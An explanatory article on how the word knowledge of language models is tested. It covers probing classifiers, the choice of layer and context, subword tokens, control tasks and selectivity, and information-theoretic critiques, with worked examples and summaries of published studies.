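# How the word knowledge of language models is tested: parts of speech, lexical relations, semantic features and similarity

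## What does it mean to test a model's knowledge of words?

A language model is a computer program that computes probabilities for sequences of words. Given the start of a sentence, it estimates which word is likely to come next, and by doing this repeatedly it can write text, as chatbots do. To do this well, the model needs a lot of information about individual words: *apple* is a noun, apples are a kind of fruit, people eat them, and an apple has more in common with a pear than with a hammer. Since about 2015, researchers in computational linguistics and cognitive science have built tests to find out how much of this information a model has learned.

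Language models need tests of their word knowledge because nobody writes that knowledge in by hand, as people did for earlier systems. In *Dictionaries of the Mind* (1985), the Princeton psychologist George Miller estimated that a system able to deal with general text would need something like 250,000 dictionary entries in a form that a machine could use. Even a vocabulary of 100,000 words would require more than 27 new definitions a day for ten years. This is a slow way to build a vocabulary, but anyone who wonders what such a system records about *apple* can read the entry. A neural language model has no entries to read. Whatever it holds about apples lies somewhere among millions or billions of numbers, which an automatic procedure adjusts during training.

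### From a word to a vector

Language models are usually trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a whole word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After *she peeled the*, a good model gives *apple* a far higher probability than *of*. Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This lowers the average of −log p(next token | tokens so far), a formula with no terms for parts of speech or word meanings.

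It is easy to trace how a small model processes a word. In *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023) trained small models to test whether pictures help them learn words. The text-only models were trained on image captions alone, using between 100,000 and 50 million tokens. The vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, including *apple*, and the model has a table with one row of 768 numbers for each. When *apple* appears in a text, the model looks up its row. A list of numbers that represents a piece of text is called a vector, or representation.

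The vector then passes through six processing steps, called layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens in the text and produces a new vector of 768 numbers. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with every row of the table and turns the results into probabilities for the next token. One appearance of *apple* therefore produces seven vectors, one from the table and six from the layers. A rarer word may consist of several tokens, each with its own vectors, and Zhuang and colleagues use the last token's vectors to represent the whole word.

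The table row for *apple* is the same whether the text is about orchards or the computer company. Miller noted in *The Lexical Component of Natural Language Processing* that the statistical methods of the 1990s also gave each word one vector, however many senses it had, while people handle multiple senses so easily that they overlook the ambiguity. A model's layers reduce this problem by changing the vector according to the preceding text, but anyone who wants to test a word's vector must then choose which one to test.

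### How a probe works

A person can't look at a vector of 768 numbers and tell that it represents a noun, but a second, much smaller program can sometimes learn to. Researchers call this program a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines it formally. The original model *f* turns a text *x* into a vector *f<sub>l</sub>*(*x*) at layer *l*, and the probe *g* uses that vector to predict some property *z*, such as the part of speech. Only the probe is trained, while the original model stays frozen. Belinkov traces the method to two studies from 2015, which applied it to plain word vectors with no layers.

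The part-of-speech test in the MIT study shows the procedure. Zhuang and colleagues ran each word through the model and stored its vector at each layer. To label the words, they used an automatic tagger on about 100 million words of fiction and gave each word its most frequent tag. They then split the words at random, using 80 percent to train the probe, 10 percent for validation, to choose the best layer and probe setting, and 10 percent to compute the final score. They did this for four different random splits.

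The training and test sets contain different words because the probe could otherwise memorize the answer for a word such as *apple* and repeat it in the test. If the probe labels *pear* a noun without having seen it in training, the likely reason is that the vector for *pear* resembles the vectors for *apple*, *table* and other training nouns in some respect that the probe has found. When a probe can predict a property for new words in this way, researchers say that the property is decodable from the vectors. The best layer is chosen using a separate set of validation words, because choosing it by its score on the test words would also inflate the result, though to a lesser degree.

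This is ordinary machine learning with a different purpose. Someone building a part-of-speech tagger wants as many correct tags as possible and will use whatever program produces them. According to *On the data requirements of probing* (2022), a probe should measure how easy the property is to decode. This makes the probe's size a problem, because a large enough probe may learn the task by itself.

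The simplest design is the linear probe. For each possible label, it multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and predicts the label with the highest total. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) writes this as softmax(*Ah* + *b*), where *h* is the vector, *A* holds the weights, *b* holds the constants, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities. A multilayer probe first computes a set of intermediate sums, replaces the negative ones with zero, and then applies a linear probe to the result: softmax(*W*<sub>2</sub> *g*(*W*<sub>1</sub>*h*)), where *g* replaces negatives with zero. With 45 part-of-speech tags and vectors of 768 numbers, the linear probe has 34,560 weights, while a multilayer probe with 1,000 intermediate sums, the default size in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, has 813,000.

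The extra step lets a probe detect more kinds of patterns. For example, if a model's vectors marked nouns by giving the fifth and ninth numbers the same sign, both positive or both negative, no weighted sum would capture the pattern. A linear probe would do badly, while a multilayer probe could learn it. The main argument for larger probes is that vectors might hold useful properties in a form that a weighted sum misses. Belinkov also reports an argument from information theory, by Pimentel and colleagues, that researchers should use the strongest probe available to measure how much information a vector holds about a property.

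I think Hewitt and Liang's reply to this line of thought is hard to answer. If the vector for *apple* preserves the word's identity, then a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any labelling of words, even one unrelated to language. Hewitt and Liang test for this with control tasks, in which the labels are random. The two camps are partly measuring different things, one the total amount of information in the vector and the other how easily a probe can extract it. Zhuang and colleagues use a linear probe for parts of speech and a multilayer one for relations between words, so their two scores don't mean quite the same thing.

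### What there is to know about a word

Choosing which properties a probe should predict requires some view of what knowing a word involves. Miller approached this question through people who only partly know a word. He retells the story of a seventh-grade teacher who told a class to look up *chaste* and use it in a sentence. One pupil wrote that the milk was chaste. The dictionary definition included "pure in thought and act", so the pupil had found part of the meaning but missed what kind of thing the word applies to.

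Miller and his colleague Patti Gildea collected thousands of such sentences from ten- and eleven-year-olds and gave a first count for 457 of them. Of the sentences with familiar words, 21 percent were odd enough to show a poor grasp of the word, compared with 63 percent of those with unfamiliar words. The most common error, in 58 of the 208 sentences with unfamiliar words, was to combine the word with others it doesn't go with. For example, a girl who learned that *stimulate* means "stir up" wrote about Mrs. Jones stimulating a cake. In another 41 of these sentences, the child used the wrong part of speech. A child can make one of these errors without the other, which is a good reason to test the parts of word knowledge separately.

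Miller returned to the subject in a 1999 article, *On Knowing a Word*, on which Zhuang and colleagues base their tests. They take from it that mastering words requires knowing how they relate to one another, and that the contexts in which a word can express a meaning are "a critical component of word knowledge". They place part of speech under context, which is reasonable because a word's part of speech limits where it can appear. They also test knowledge of the basic properties of what a word names, such as that apples are edible. The invented examples below show how each kind of test could be applied to *apple*.

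| Part of word knowledge | What the test asks | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Word class | Is *apple* a noun, a verb or something else? | A probe on the vector for *apple* |
| Relations to other words | Is *fruit* a synonym of *apple*, its opposite, its category, a part of it, or unrelated? | A probe on the difference between the two words' vectors |
| Properties | Which properties do people list for an apple: edible, red, grows on trees? | A probe on the vector for *apple* |
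| Similarity | Is *apple* closer to *pear* than to *hammer*, as people judge it to be? | The distance between vectors |
| Fitting contexts | Is *Eat your apple* more probable than *Wear your apple*? | The probabilities that the model gives to sentences |

*Learning English vocabulary from word cards* describes a different scheme, by the applied linguist Paul Nation. It divides word knowledge into form, meaning and use, and separates what a learner needs to understand a word from what they need to produce it. Form includes how a word sounds, which the MIT tests do not cover and a model trained only on written text never encounters.

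### Probes, distances and answers

The last column of the table lists three sources of evidence, which fail in different ways. Probes are by far the most common. In *Holmes: A Benchmark to Assess the Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues surveyed 274 studies published up to August 2023 and found that 74 percent relied on probes of the kind above. Researchers had tested BERT, which Google released in 2018, on 72 percent of the tasks, but had rarely tested the larger models of the 2020s.

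Comparing vectors directly requires no training, so the result can't be due to something a probe learned. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the sum of the products of the matching numbers in two vectors, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the cosine for *apple* and *pear* is higher than for *apple* and *hammer*, the model's vectors match human judgment on that comparison. But the cosine combines all 768 numbers, so it can miss a property that depends on only a few of them, even though a probe would find it.

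The third source is the model's output. Researchers can ask a chatbot whether an apple is a fruit, or they can compare the probabilities a model gives two sentences. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Zhuang and colleagues built about 480,000 sentence pairs for this kind of comparison, each with a real sentence and a version with one word changed, such as *Wear your shoes* and *Eat your shoes*. The score is the share of pairs in which the model being tested gives the real sentence the higher probability, and random guessing would get about half right. They used a larger language model, OPT-6.7B, to choose the changed sentences, so the score partly reflects agreement with OPT-6.7B about which sentences are unlikely.

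A model can fail a direct question about nouns because it doesn't understand nouns or because it is bad at following instructions, so Waldis and colleagues favour probes. They borrow the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's unconscious grasp of a language, and performance, the actual use of it. I put more weight on performance than they do, because a model uses words only through its output. Output is also all that outsiders can test in commercial models whose makers keep the vectors private.

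### Three claims that a score might support

Suppose a probe gets 95 percent of its test words right. Someone might conclude that the vectors contain information about part of speech, that the model uses this information to predict the next token, or that the model at least partly understands the words. Papers too often blur the differences between claims like these. Belinkov found that researchers take a good score as a sign of the "quality" of the vectors, or of how "readable" or "extractable" the information is, often without defining these terms.

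A probe's score is mainly evidence that information is present in the model's vectors, and even then researchers must first account for what the probe itself learned. The score is much weaker evidence that the model uses the information. Researchers train the probe after the model is finished, so the probe can succeed even if the model's predictions don't depend on what it finds. Similarly, a botanist can work out past rainfall from tree rings, though the tree doesn't use that record. To show that a model uses the information, someone has to change the vectors and see whether the predictions change too. Researchers still raise this old problem. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) look back on the many probing studies of 2016 to 2019 and urge care about what to conclude from the presence of information in a network.

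Understanding is even harder to test, because people disagree about what counts as understanding. Someone who can say that "apple" is a noun and that an apple is an edible fruit similar to a pear would normally get credit for knowing the word, without anyone examining their brain. Whether a model deserves the same credit for the same answers depends partly on whether a word's meaning consists only of its relations to other words or also requires some contact with the things it refers to, a question that probe scores cannot settle.

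## Which of a model's vectors should stand for a word?

A probe needs one vector for each word, but a language model can produce thousands. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, so it produces 65 vectors for each token, one at the input and one after each layer. If *apple* appears in 50 sentences, it has 3,250 vectors of 5,120 numbers each. A word split into three tokens has three times as many.

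A researcher has to decide what text to put around the word, which token's vector to take, and which layer to take it from. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) found that the choice of surrounding text alone can matter about as much as the choice of model.

### Words in pieces

When a model reads a rarer word in several pieces, the pieces often don't match the parts of the word that carry meaning. In an example from *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), Meta's Llama-2-7B reads *northeastern* as *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*. It reads *Hawaii* as two pieces when the word is capitalized and as four when it isn't.

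Some researchers, including Zhuang and colleagues, represent a word split into several tokens by the vector of its last token, and others use the mean of all its tokens' vectors. The case for the last token is strongest in models that process text from left to right, where each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Llama-2-7B splits *northeastern* into four tokens, and the vector for the first, *n*, is unaffected by the rest of the word. Only the vector for the last, *astern*, can reflect the whole word, and a mean mixes it with three vectors that can't.

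Studies of how models assemble words support this. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) traced a word's representation to the position of its last token. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) located the assembly of English words in layer 1 of Llama-2-7B. They used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of the model into another to see which ones make a difference. They found that attention, which moves information between tokens, carries a signal from the word's earlier tokens to its last one. The rest of the layer then combines that signal with the last token's own vector.

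There is also some evidence for the mean. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods on whole sentences by checking whether a sentence's vector was closer to that of a paraphrase than to that of a sentence with similar wording but a different meaning. The mean generally did better. But a sentence's meaning is spread over many words, so this result may not hold for the four pieces of *northeastern*.

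### What comes after the word

A left-to-right model has the same limitation with whole sentences. In *The bank was muddy* and *The bank was closed*, the text up to *bank* is identical, so the model computes identical vectors for *bank* at every layer, although the first is a riverside and the second a business. The model can't use later text because it is trained to predict the next token and must not have access to that token. Such models are called decoders. Encoders such as BERT learn by filling in hidden words in the middle of a text, so their vectors use the text on both sides of a word.

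Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, tested what happens when a decoder can use the context on both sides of a word. They used versions of Llama-2-7B and a smaller related model, with 1.3 billion parameters, that another team had trained further. In this extra training, attention worked in both directions and the model had to reconstruct hidden tokens. Some versions were then trained with contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of texts with the same meaning together and pushes other vectors apart.

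One test used five-word sentences with a subject, a verb and an object. A probe had to predict, for example, whether the subject was a living thing, from each word's vector in turn. With the original Llama, the probe did badly on words before the subject, as expected, because those vectors contain nothing about later words. With BERT, it did well at every position. Two-way attention brought Llama close to BERT's pattern, but the probe's accuracy on words after the subject now fell with distance from the subject, whereas it had been fairly stable in the original model. Contrastive learning largely corrected this decline.

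For many word properties, the missing text to the right of the word mattered little. When the probe had to predict how concrete people judged a word in its sentence, or how strongly they linked it to sight, hearing and other senses, the original Llama models did about as well as BERT, and two-way attention alone made them worse. On a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, Llama did best with contrastive learning. Feng and colleagues took every vector from the final layer, which is often a poor choice in a decoder, so their scores probably understate the original models' word knowledge.

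There are cheaper remedies than retraining. Feng and colleagues describe a method by Springer and colleagues that feeds the text to the model twice, so that the second *bank* comes after the whole sentence. A researcher can also write a sentence that puts the useful text first, such as *What is the meaning of the word bank?*

### Alone, in a template, or in many sentences

Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) made the first broad comparison of these options in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*. They extracted vectors from BERT models for English, German, Russian, Finnish, Chinese and Turkish in 24 ways. They scored the vectors on five tasks: judging similarity, completing analogies, finding translations, retrieving documents in another language and predicting relations between words. Vectors averaged over 10 or 100 sentences beat vectors for the word alone, and 100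 sentences were only slightly better than 10. The gap between averaged and isolated vectors was sometimes small, as in one English–Finnish translation test where the isolated words scored 0.486 and the ten-sentence averages 0.503, where 1 is perfect. Scores also improved when the average excluded the markers that BERT adds at the start and end of a text.

Some newer models do much worse with isolated words. *One Word Is Not Enough* (Ranjan, 2025) tested seven models that turn a text into a single vector, mostly for search. It compared the cosine between two words' vectors with human similarity ratings for the 999 word pairs in SimLex-999. For one model, voyage-3, the correlation was −0.07 with bare words, as if it had no knowledge of word similarity, but 0.59 when *Represent the semantic concept:* came before each word.

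A space before a word can also change the result. Some models have one token for *cat* at the start of a text and another for *cat* after a space, which is the form that appears in running text. Adding a space before each word raised the correlation for Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-8B from 0.29 to 0.50, but lowered it for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large from 0.57 to 0.49.

Tikhomirova and Wulff made the most thorough comparison, published in January 2026. Writing *h<sub>l</sub>*(*w*, *c*) for the vector of word *w* at layer *l* in context *c*, they computed three vectors for each word:

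- isolated: *h<sub>l</sub>*(*w*, ∅), with no context
- template: *h<sub>l</sub>*(*w*, *s*), where *s* is *What is the meaning of the word [w]?*
- averaged: (1/50) Σ<sub>i</sub> *h<sub>l</sub>*(*w*, *s<sub>i</sub>*), the mean over 50 sentences from a large collection of web text

The study used five encoders and five decoders, and represented each word by the mean of the vectors for its pieces. The probes had to predict 58 psycholinguistic features, which are measurements of words that psychologists use. Most came from people, such as ratings of how pleasant or concrete a word is, the age at which people learn it, and how quickly they recognise it. Others, such as frequency, came from counts in texts. The word list had 9,966 entries.

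The probe was a ridge regression, a linear probe that predicts a number instead of a label. It minimises the squared error plus a penalty, α times the sum of the squared weights. Gemma-3-27B's vectors have 5,376 numbers, but each probe had only 3,200 training words. Without a penalty, a probe with more weights than training words can usually fit any ratings exactly, including random ones. For each feature, layer and type of vector, Tikhomirova and Wulff drew 4,000 words, split them into fifths, and tested each fifth with a probe trained on the other four. They did this ten times and averaged the 50 scores.

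The score was R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average rating. A perfect probe scores 1, one that only matches that guess scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Vectors computed in context raised the median R² by 0.106 over vectors of isolated words, and R² rose for all 58 features. Averaging a word's vectors over 50 sentences did somewhat better than using the template, but it takes 50 runs of the model per word. Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest the template is good enough for large studies.

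Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, got the opposite ranking with a different measure. They gave eight decoders a word and 16 candidates, and had each model pick the two most closely related to it. From millions of trials with 5,000 common nouns, they computed how similar any two nouns were according to the model's choices, and compared this with the similarity of the nouns' vectors. The average correlation was 0.43 for vectors from the same template question and 0.35 for vectors averaged over 50 sentences.

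This is probably because an average over 50 uses of *bank* mixes its river and money senses. That average may suit a human rating of *bank* in general, but it is a worse match for what a model does when asked about the word. The template may also have had an advantage because it resembles the questions that produced the choices. Either way, a researcher should choose the context according to what the vector is meant to predict.

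### Which layer?

Vulić and colleagues found that BERT's lower layers were best for word knowledge. On English similarity, layer 1 scored 0.513, layer 9 0.361 and layer 12 0.390. In every task they broke down by layer, the best of the 12 layers was among the first five. Averaging several lower layers did better still. They argued that lower layers hold more of the information about a word that stays the same across sentences, while higher layers adapt the vector to the particular sentence.

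Li and Subramani (2025) later confirmed part of this in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, which probed 25 models in six languages for a word's dictionary form, such as *walk* for *walked*, and its inflection, such as past tense. In English, linear probes found the dictionary form with 80 to 100 percent accuracy in early layers and lower accuracy in deeper ones. In Turkish, accuracy fell from 95 to 25 percent. Accuracy on inflection stayed above 90 percent at most depths in every language except Turkish, where it was slightly lower. Finding the dictionary form is a harder task, since there are thousands of dictionary forms and only a few inflections, and Li and Subramani say this could explain part of the gap. The decline isn't always smooth. Rizwan and colleagues found that a token's identity was hardest to decode in the middle layers, became easier later, and then got harder again near the end.

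Lower layers are not best for word meaning in every model or on every test. In *Representation and Pre-Activation of Lexical-Semantic Knowledge in Neural Language Models*, Derby, Miller and Devereux (2021) found that the vectors of a 24-layer GPT-2 matched human similarity ratings best at layers 2 to 8, but properties that people list for things, such as *is round* for an apple, were easiest to decode at layers 21 to 23. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) summarises a 2024 study of Llama-2 by Liu and colleagues, in which word meaning was captured best around layers 6 to 8 of 32, whereas in encoders later layers usually do better.

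In a decoder, the final layer's output at *apple* is used to predict the next token, so information about apples is less useful there. Derby and colleagues found that scores dropped sharply at this layer. They also took vectors from the position just before each word, where GPT-2 has to predict the word without having read it. On most tests, those vectors scored best at layer 23, which fits the view that late layers serve to predict the next token.

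Tikhomirova and Wulff found much the same on a larger scale. They ranked layers mainly by a control-adjusted score, which is the probe's R² on the real ratings minus its R² on shuffled ratings. By this score, the final layer was not the best for any feature in any model. In decoders, the best layer was in the last fifth of the layers in 0.86 percent of cases by the adjusted score and 0.52 percent by raw R².

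For encoders, the best layer was in the last fifth of the layers in 7.41 percent of cases by the adjusted score, but in 29.66 percent by raw R², which is more than an even spread would give. The scores differ because the adjusted score subtracts the R² on shuffled ratings, which was always negative, between −0.58 and −0.01. Subtracting it raises every score, most of all where the probe did worst on the shuffled ratings. For example, if layer 22 has a raw R² of 0.60 and a shuffled R² of −0.03, its adjusted score is 0.63. If layer 12 has 0.58 and −0.10, its adjusted score is 0.68, which is higher, although the probe predicts the real ratings better from layer 22.

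If the two scores rank a pair of layers differently, the probe must handle noise worse at one layer than at the other. The evidence against late layers is therefore strong for decoders, where both scores agree, but much weaker for encoders. Raw R² on unseen words is the more direct measure of which layers make human ratings easiest to predict.

The order in which features peak is less sensitive to such choices. Tikhomirova and Wulff used all the layers, not just the best one, to compute a centre of mass for each feature. This is the average depth of the layers, weighted by how far each one's adjusted score exceeds that of the worst layer. Frequency and other facts about a word's usage came earlier than concreteness, pleasantness and social meaning, which have more to do with experience and feeling. With averaged vectors, the order correlated above 0.30 between every pair of models, and above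 0.70 between some models of the same type. The order also held when they left out frequency and the variety of contexts in which a word appears.

The scores changed gradually across layers. With vectors computed in context, much of the network kept 80 to 90 percent of the peak score. Isolated words produced sharper and later peaks, so a study that used only them could report that a feature is confined to a few layers when a different input would have shown it spread across more. Many of the 58 features also overlap, because people tend to learn frequent words early and recognise them quickly.

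### Picking the best layer without fooling yourself

With so many layers to choose from, it is tempting to try them all and report the highest test score. To see how much this can inflate a result, suppose that a model has seven vectors per word, like the small models of Zhuang and colleagues, and that a probe on any of them would label 80 percent of new words correctly. No layer is really better than another. A test on 400 words typically misses the true figure by about 2 points, since √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, so the results might look like this invented example:

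| Layer | Score on validation words | Score on test words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (table row) | 79% | 80% |
| 1 | 81% | 78% |
| 2 | 80% | 83% |
| 3 | 83% | 80% |
| 4 | 78% | 81% |
| 5 | 80% | 79% |
| 6 | 79% | 79% |

A researcher who picks the layer with the best test score reports 83 percent at layer 2, which is 3 points too high, and may add a theory about why layer 2 is special. A researcher who uses the validation words to pick the layer chooses layer 3 and reports its test score, 80 percent. Layer 3 was also chosen by luck, but that luck doesn't carry over to the test words. If the errors at the seven layers were independent, the best test score would average about 82.7 percent, and the inflation would be larger with 65 layers. In practice, neighbouring layers tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the inflation.

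Reporting the highest score of any layer overstates performance by an amount that varies a lot. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed twelve layers per model and found that the highest score exceeded the score of a layer chosen on other words by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) made a similar comparison for models of brain-wave recordings and found a drop of 0.034 on average and 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of its 36 comparisons, the highest-scoring middle layer beat the model's output, but the middle layer chosen on validation data scored below it.

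Derby and colleagues picked the best of GPT-2's 24 layers for each benchmark using scores on that same benchmark, so the top scores they report are probably a little high. This choice doesn't affect the general pattern across layers.

The same problem arises with any option that a researcher tries on the test data, including the text around the word. Ranjan reports the best of eight formats for each model and benchmark. The jump for voyage-3 is far too big to be luck, but the gain of 0.04 for all-mpnet-base-v2 could be partly luck. A format that raises the score on one benchmark may also lower it on another. For Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, *Represent the semantic concept:* gave the best result on SimLex-999, raising the correlation from 0.60 to 0.69, but the same format lowered it from 0.72 to 0.65 on WordSim-353, another list of word pairs.

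## Does the model encode parts of speech, or does the probe learn them?

Probes find parts of speech easily. On newspaper text, even a linear probe on the vectors of ELMo, a language model released shortly before BERT, tags about 97 percent of the words correctly. ELMo's vectors may encode parts of speech, or they may only identify each word. If they only identify words, the probe learned from its training labels that *table* and *river* are nouns, and its accuracy is due more to its own training than to ELMo's.

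### One label per occurrence, or one label per word

The part-of-speech test has two versions. In the first, the probe labels each occurrence of a word in a sentence. *Love* is a noun in *their love lasted* and a verb in *they love jazz*, so the probe can get both right only if the vector reflects the sentence. Hewitt and Liang ran this version on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text that people tagged by hand. Its 45 tags are finer than the school categories and, for example, separate singular nouns from plural ones. The training part has 39,832 sentences and about 950,000 words.

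In the second version, which the MIT suite uses, each word gets one label that it keeps in every sentence. Zhuang and colleagues took their labels from Stanza, an automatic tagger, which they ran on the fiction part of the Corpus of Contemporary American English, so *love* gets whichever tag it has most often in American fiction. The word list contains every word from the suite's tests of similarity, relations and properties. The property test alone has 3,554 words, so each test set of 10 percent has at least 355. With that many words, a probe whose true accuracy on new words is 90 percent typically scores within about 1.6 points of that.

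Their probe is a linear support vector classifier. It works like the linear probe described earlier, except that its weights are trained to separate the words with a given tag from all other words by a wide margin. A constant, C, sets how heavily each word on the wrong side counts against that margin. Zhuang and colleagues tried C values of 0.01, 1 and 100, and chose both C and the layer by the average validation score across all four splits. The splits reshuffle the same words, so a word used to choose the layer in one split can be a test word in another, which may raise the final scores slightly.

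Labelling word types ignores ambiguity, and the labels include whatever mistakes Stanza makes. But labelling types makes it easy to keep the training words out of the test. This is much harder with running text, because any two sets of English sentences share most of their frequent words. A probe that can identify the word from its vector could then output the tag the word had in training. It would make mistakes on ambiguous words like *love*, but most words nearly always have the same tag.

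### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much a probe could achieve by repeating tags in this way. They built a second task that a probe can only solve by memorising words:

1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. For each type, draw one of the 45 tags at random, giving each tag the same probability that it has in real text.
3. Give every occurrence of the word the tag it drew. If *the* draws "past-tense verb", then every *the* in the training and test sentences is a past-tense verb.
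4. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors, with the random tags in place of the real ones, and score it on the held-out sentences.
5. Subtract this score from the score on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The best possible score on the random tags depends on how many of the held-out words also occur in training, because the probe can only guess the tags of those that do not.

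The results for ELMo's first layer, in percent, include two probes that Hewitt and Liang deliberately made smaller:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 intermediate sums | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Multilayer, 10 intermediate sums | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags and by more than 21 points on random ones, so its extra weights help almost entirely with memorising. Cutting the intermediate sums from 1,000 to 10 barely lowered accuracy on the real task, so the usual probes were far bigger than the task required. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity, because a probe needs fewer examples to learn real tags than random ones. Dropout, which randomly sets some of the numbers to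 zero during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not raise selectivity. With it, the multilayer probe scored 97.5 on real tags and 93.4 on random ones.

With a selectivity of 4.5, accuracy alone can't rule out that the probe reached 92.8 percent on the real task by memorising words. But the probe may not have needed to, because real tags may let it learn a pattern that covers thousands of nouns at once.

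*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020), from Charles University in Prague, measured how much a probe memorises when it is trained on the real tags. The researchers split the training sentences at random into two halves and trained the probe on one half, using vectors from a system that translates Czech into English. They then compared its accuracy on test words that occur only in that half with its accuracy on test words that occur only in the other half. If the probe had memorised nothing, the two accuracies would be equal.

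The linear probe memorised heavily when it was given the system's static vectors, which have one vector per word. After training on 50 sentences, it correctly tagged 98.5 percent of seen words and 74.3 percent of unseen words. With 30,000 sentences, the gap was still 5.4 points. For vectors that depend on the sentence, the linear probe had almost no gap at 30,000 sentences (95.8 percent on seen words and 95.9 percent on unseen words), and the multilayer probe's gap was 1.6 points. So a probe that can memorise many words may do little memorising when the vectors provide more useful information.

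The method covers mostly rarer words, however. If a word occurs in *k* training sentences, the chance that all of them fall in the unseen half is about (1/2)<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 1 in 8 for three sentences and about 1 in 1,000 for ten. The method therefore cannot test *the*, and it can test almost no common nouns or verbs.

### When the test words are new

The MIT suite rules out this kind of memorisation, since none of its test words appear in training. But this also makes Hewitt and Liang's control useless. Suppose 60 percent of the words on a list are nouns, 25 percent verbs and 15 percent adjectives, and a researcher assigns labels at random in the same proportions. The label assigned to *apple* is unrelated to the one assigned to *pear*, so training on *apple* can't help with *pear*. The best a probe can do on new words is to answer "noun" every time and be right 60 percent of the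 time.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the letters in words, does not use control tasks. One reason it gives is that its training and test words don't overlap, so a probe that memorised its training words would score at chance on the test words.

A researcher who computes selectivity anyway can get a misleading figure. In the invented example, a probe that always answers "noun" when trained on the random labels scores 60 percent on them. A probe that fits the random training labels closely will give new words a mixture of labels in about the same proportions as the training labels, and will be right 0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 44.5 percent of the time. If both probes get 90 percent on the real labels, their selectivities are 30 and 45.5. The second probe looks much better only because it fits the random labels more closely.

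The same thing happens with ratings and other numerical properties, where the score is R². Take a probe that has fitted random ratings and now predicts ratings for new words. If its predictions have the right average but no connection with the true values, its squared error is the variance of the ratings plus the variance of the predictions, so

R² = −Var(predictions) / Var(ratings),

which is below zero whenever the predictions vary at all. As in the earlier example of layers 12 and 22, subtracting a negative control raises selectivity above the raw score.

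Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used a control of this kind when probing how predictable a token is from the one or two tokens before it. Their control gives each combination of tokens a random value. A probe can't predict the value of a combination it wasn't trained on, so the same inflation is possible. A stronger penalty on the weights limits the inflation by keeping predictions close to the average. Tikhomirova and Wulff chose their penalty from values between 1,000 and 10,000.

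With new test words, a better comparison is a probe given only the shortcuts a researcher worries about. The most obvious shortcut is word endings, since English words in *-ness* are nearly always nouns and words in *-ly* are usually adverbs. The MIT suite represents a word split into several pieces by its last piece, so the model looks up the same row of its table for two rare words that both end in the piece *-ness*, and a probe that has learned the label of one will give it to the other. Using endings is legitimate, since English speakers rely on them too, but it takes no knowledge of how anyone uses the word. A probe trained on spelling alone would show how much of the score endings can explain.

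A word's ending can also mislead a probe. Hewitt and Liang found that their multilayer probe often mislabelled the singular proper noun *Systems*, in a company name such as *Environmental Systems Co.*, as a plural proper noun, while their linear probe did this much less. They suggest that the multilayer probe picked up signs of plurality and of proper nouns separately and combined them into a tag that ELMo's vectors didn't support.

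A probe can also use word frequency as a shortcut, because the most frequent English words are mostly articles, pronouns and prepositions. To provide a baseline in the MIT study, Zhuang and colleagues trained some models on single words without any sentence or picture, so these models could learn how frequent a word is but nothing about its meaning or grammar. Models that learned each word from pictures barely beat this baseline on parts of speech. Models trained on whole captions did better, as did models that saw only three consecutive words at a time, which needed less data than the whole-caption models to learn parts of speech. This suggests that models learn parts of speech mostly from neighbouring words, as one would expect in a language where *the* often comes before a noun.

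### How much information, or how easy to get at?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorising. In their view, a probe should measure how much information the vector holds about the tag. Information theory has an exact quantity for this, the mutual information between the tag *T* and the vector *R*:

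I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*)

H(*T*) is the uncertainty about a word's tag before anyone looks at the vector, and H(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. Nobody can compute H(*T* | *R*) directly, but a probe gives an upper limit. If the probe assigns the correct tag a probability *p*, the average of −log<sub>2</sub> *p* over many words can't be lower than H(*T* | *R*). A better probe brings this average closer to H(*T* | *R*), so deliberately choosing a weaker probe gives a worse estimate.

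They also object to the control task itself, because it gives each word a single tag and so removes the ambiguity that makes real tagging hard. The task's ideal solver has no trained weights and just looks up the tag a word had in training, guessing the most frequent tag for new words. They also ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising, when people also learn words partly by memory.

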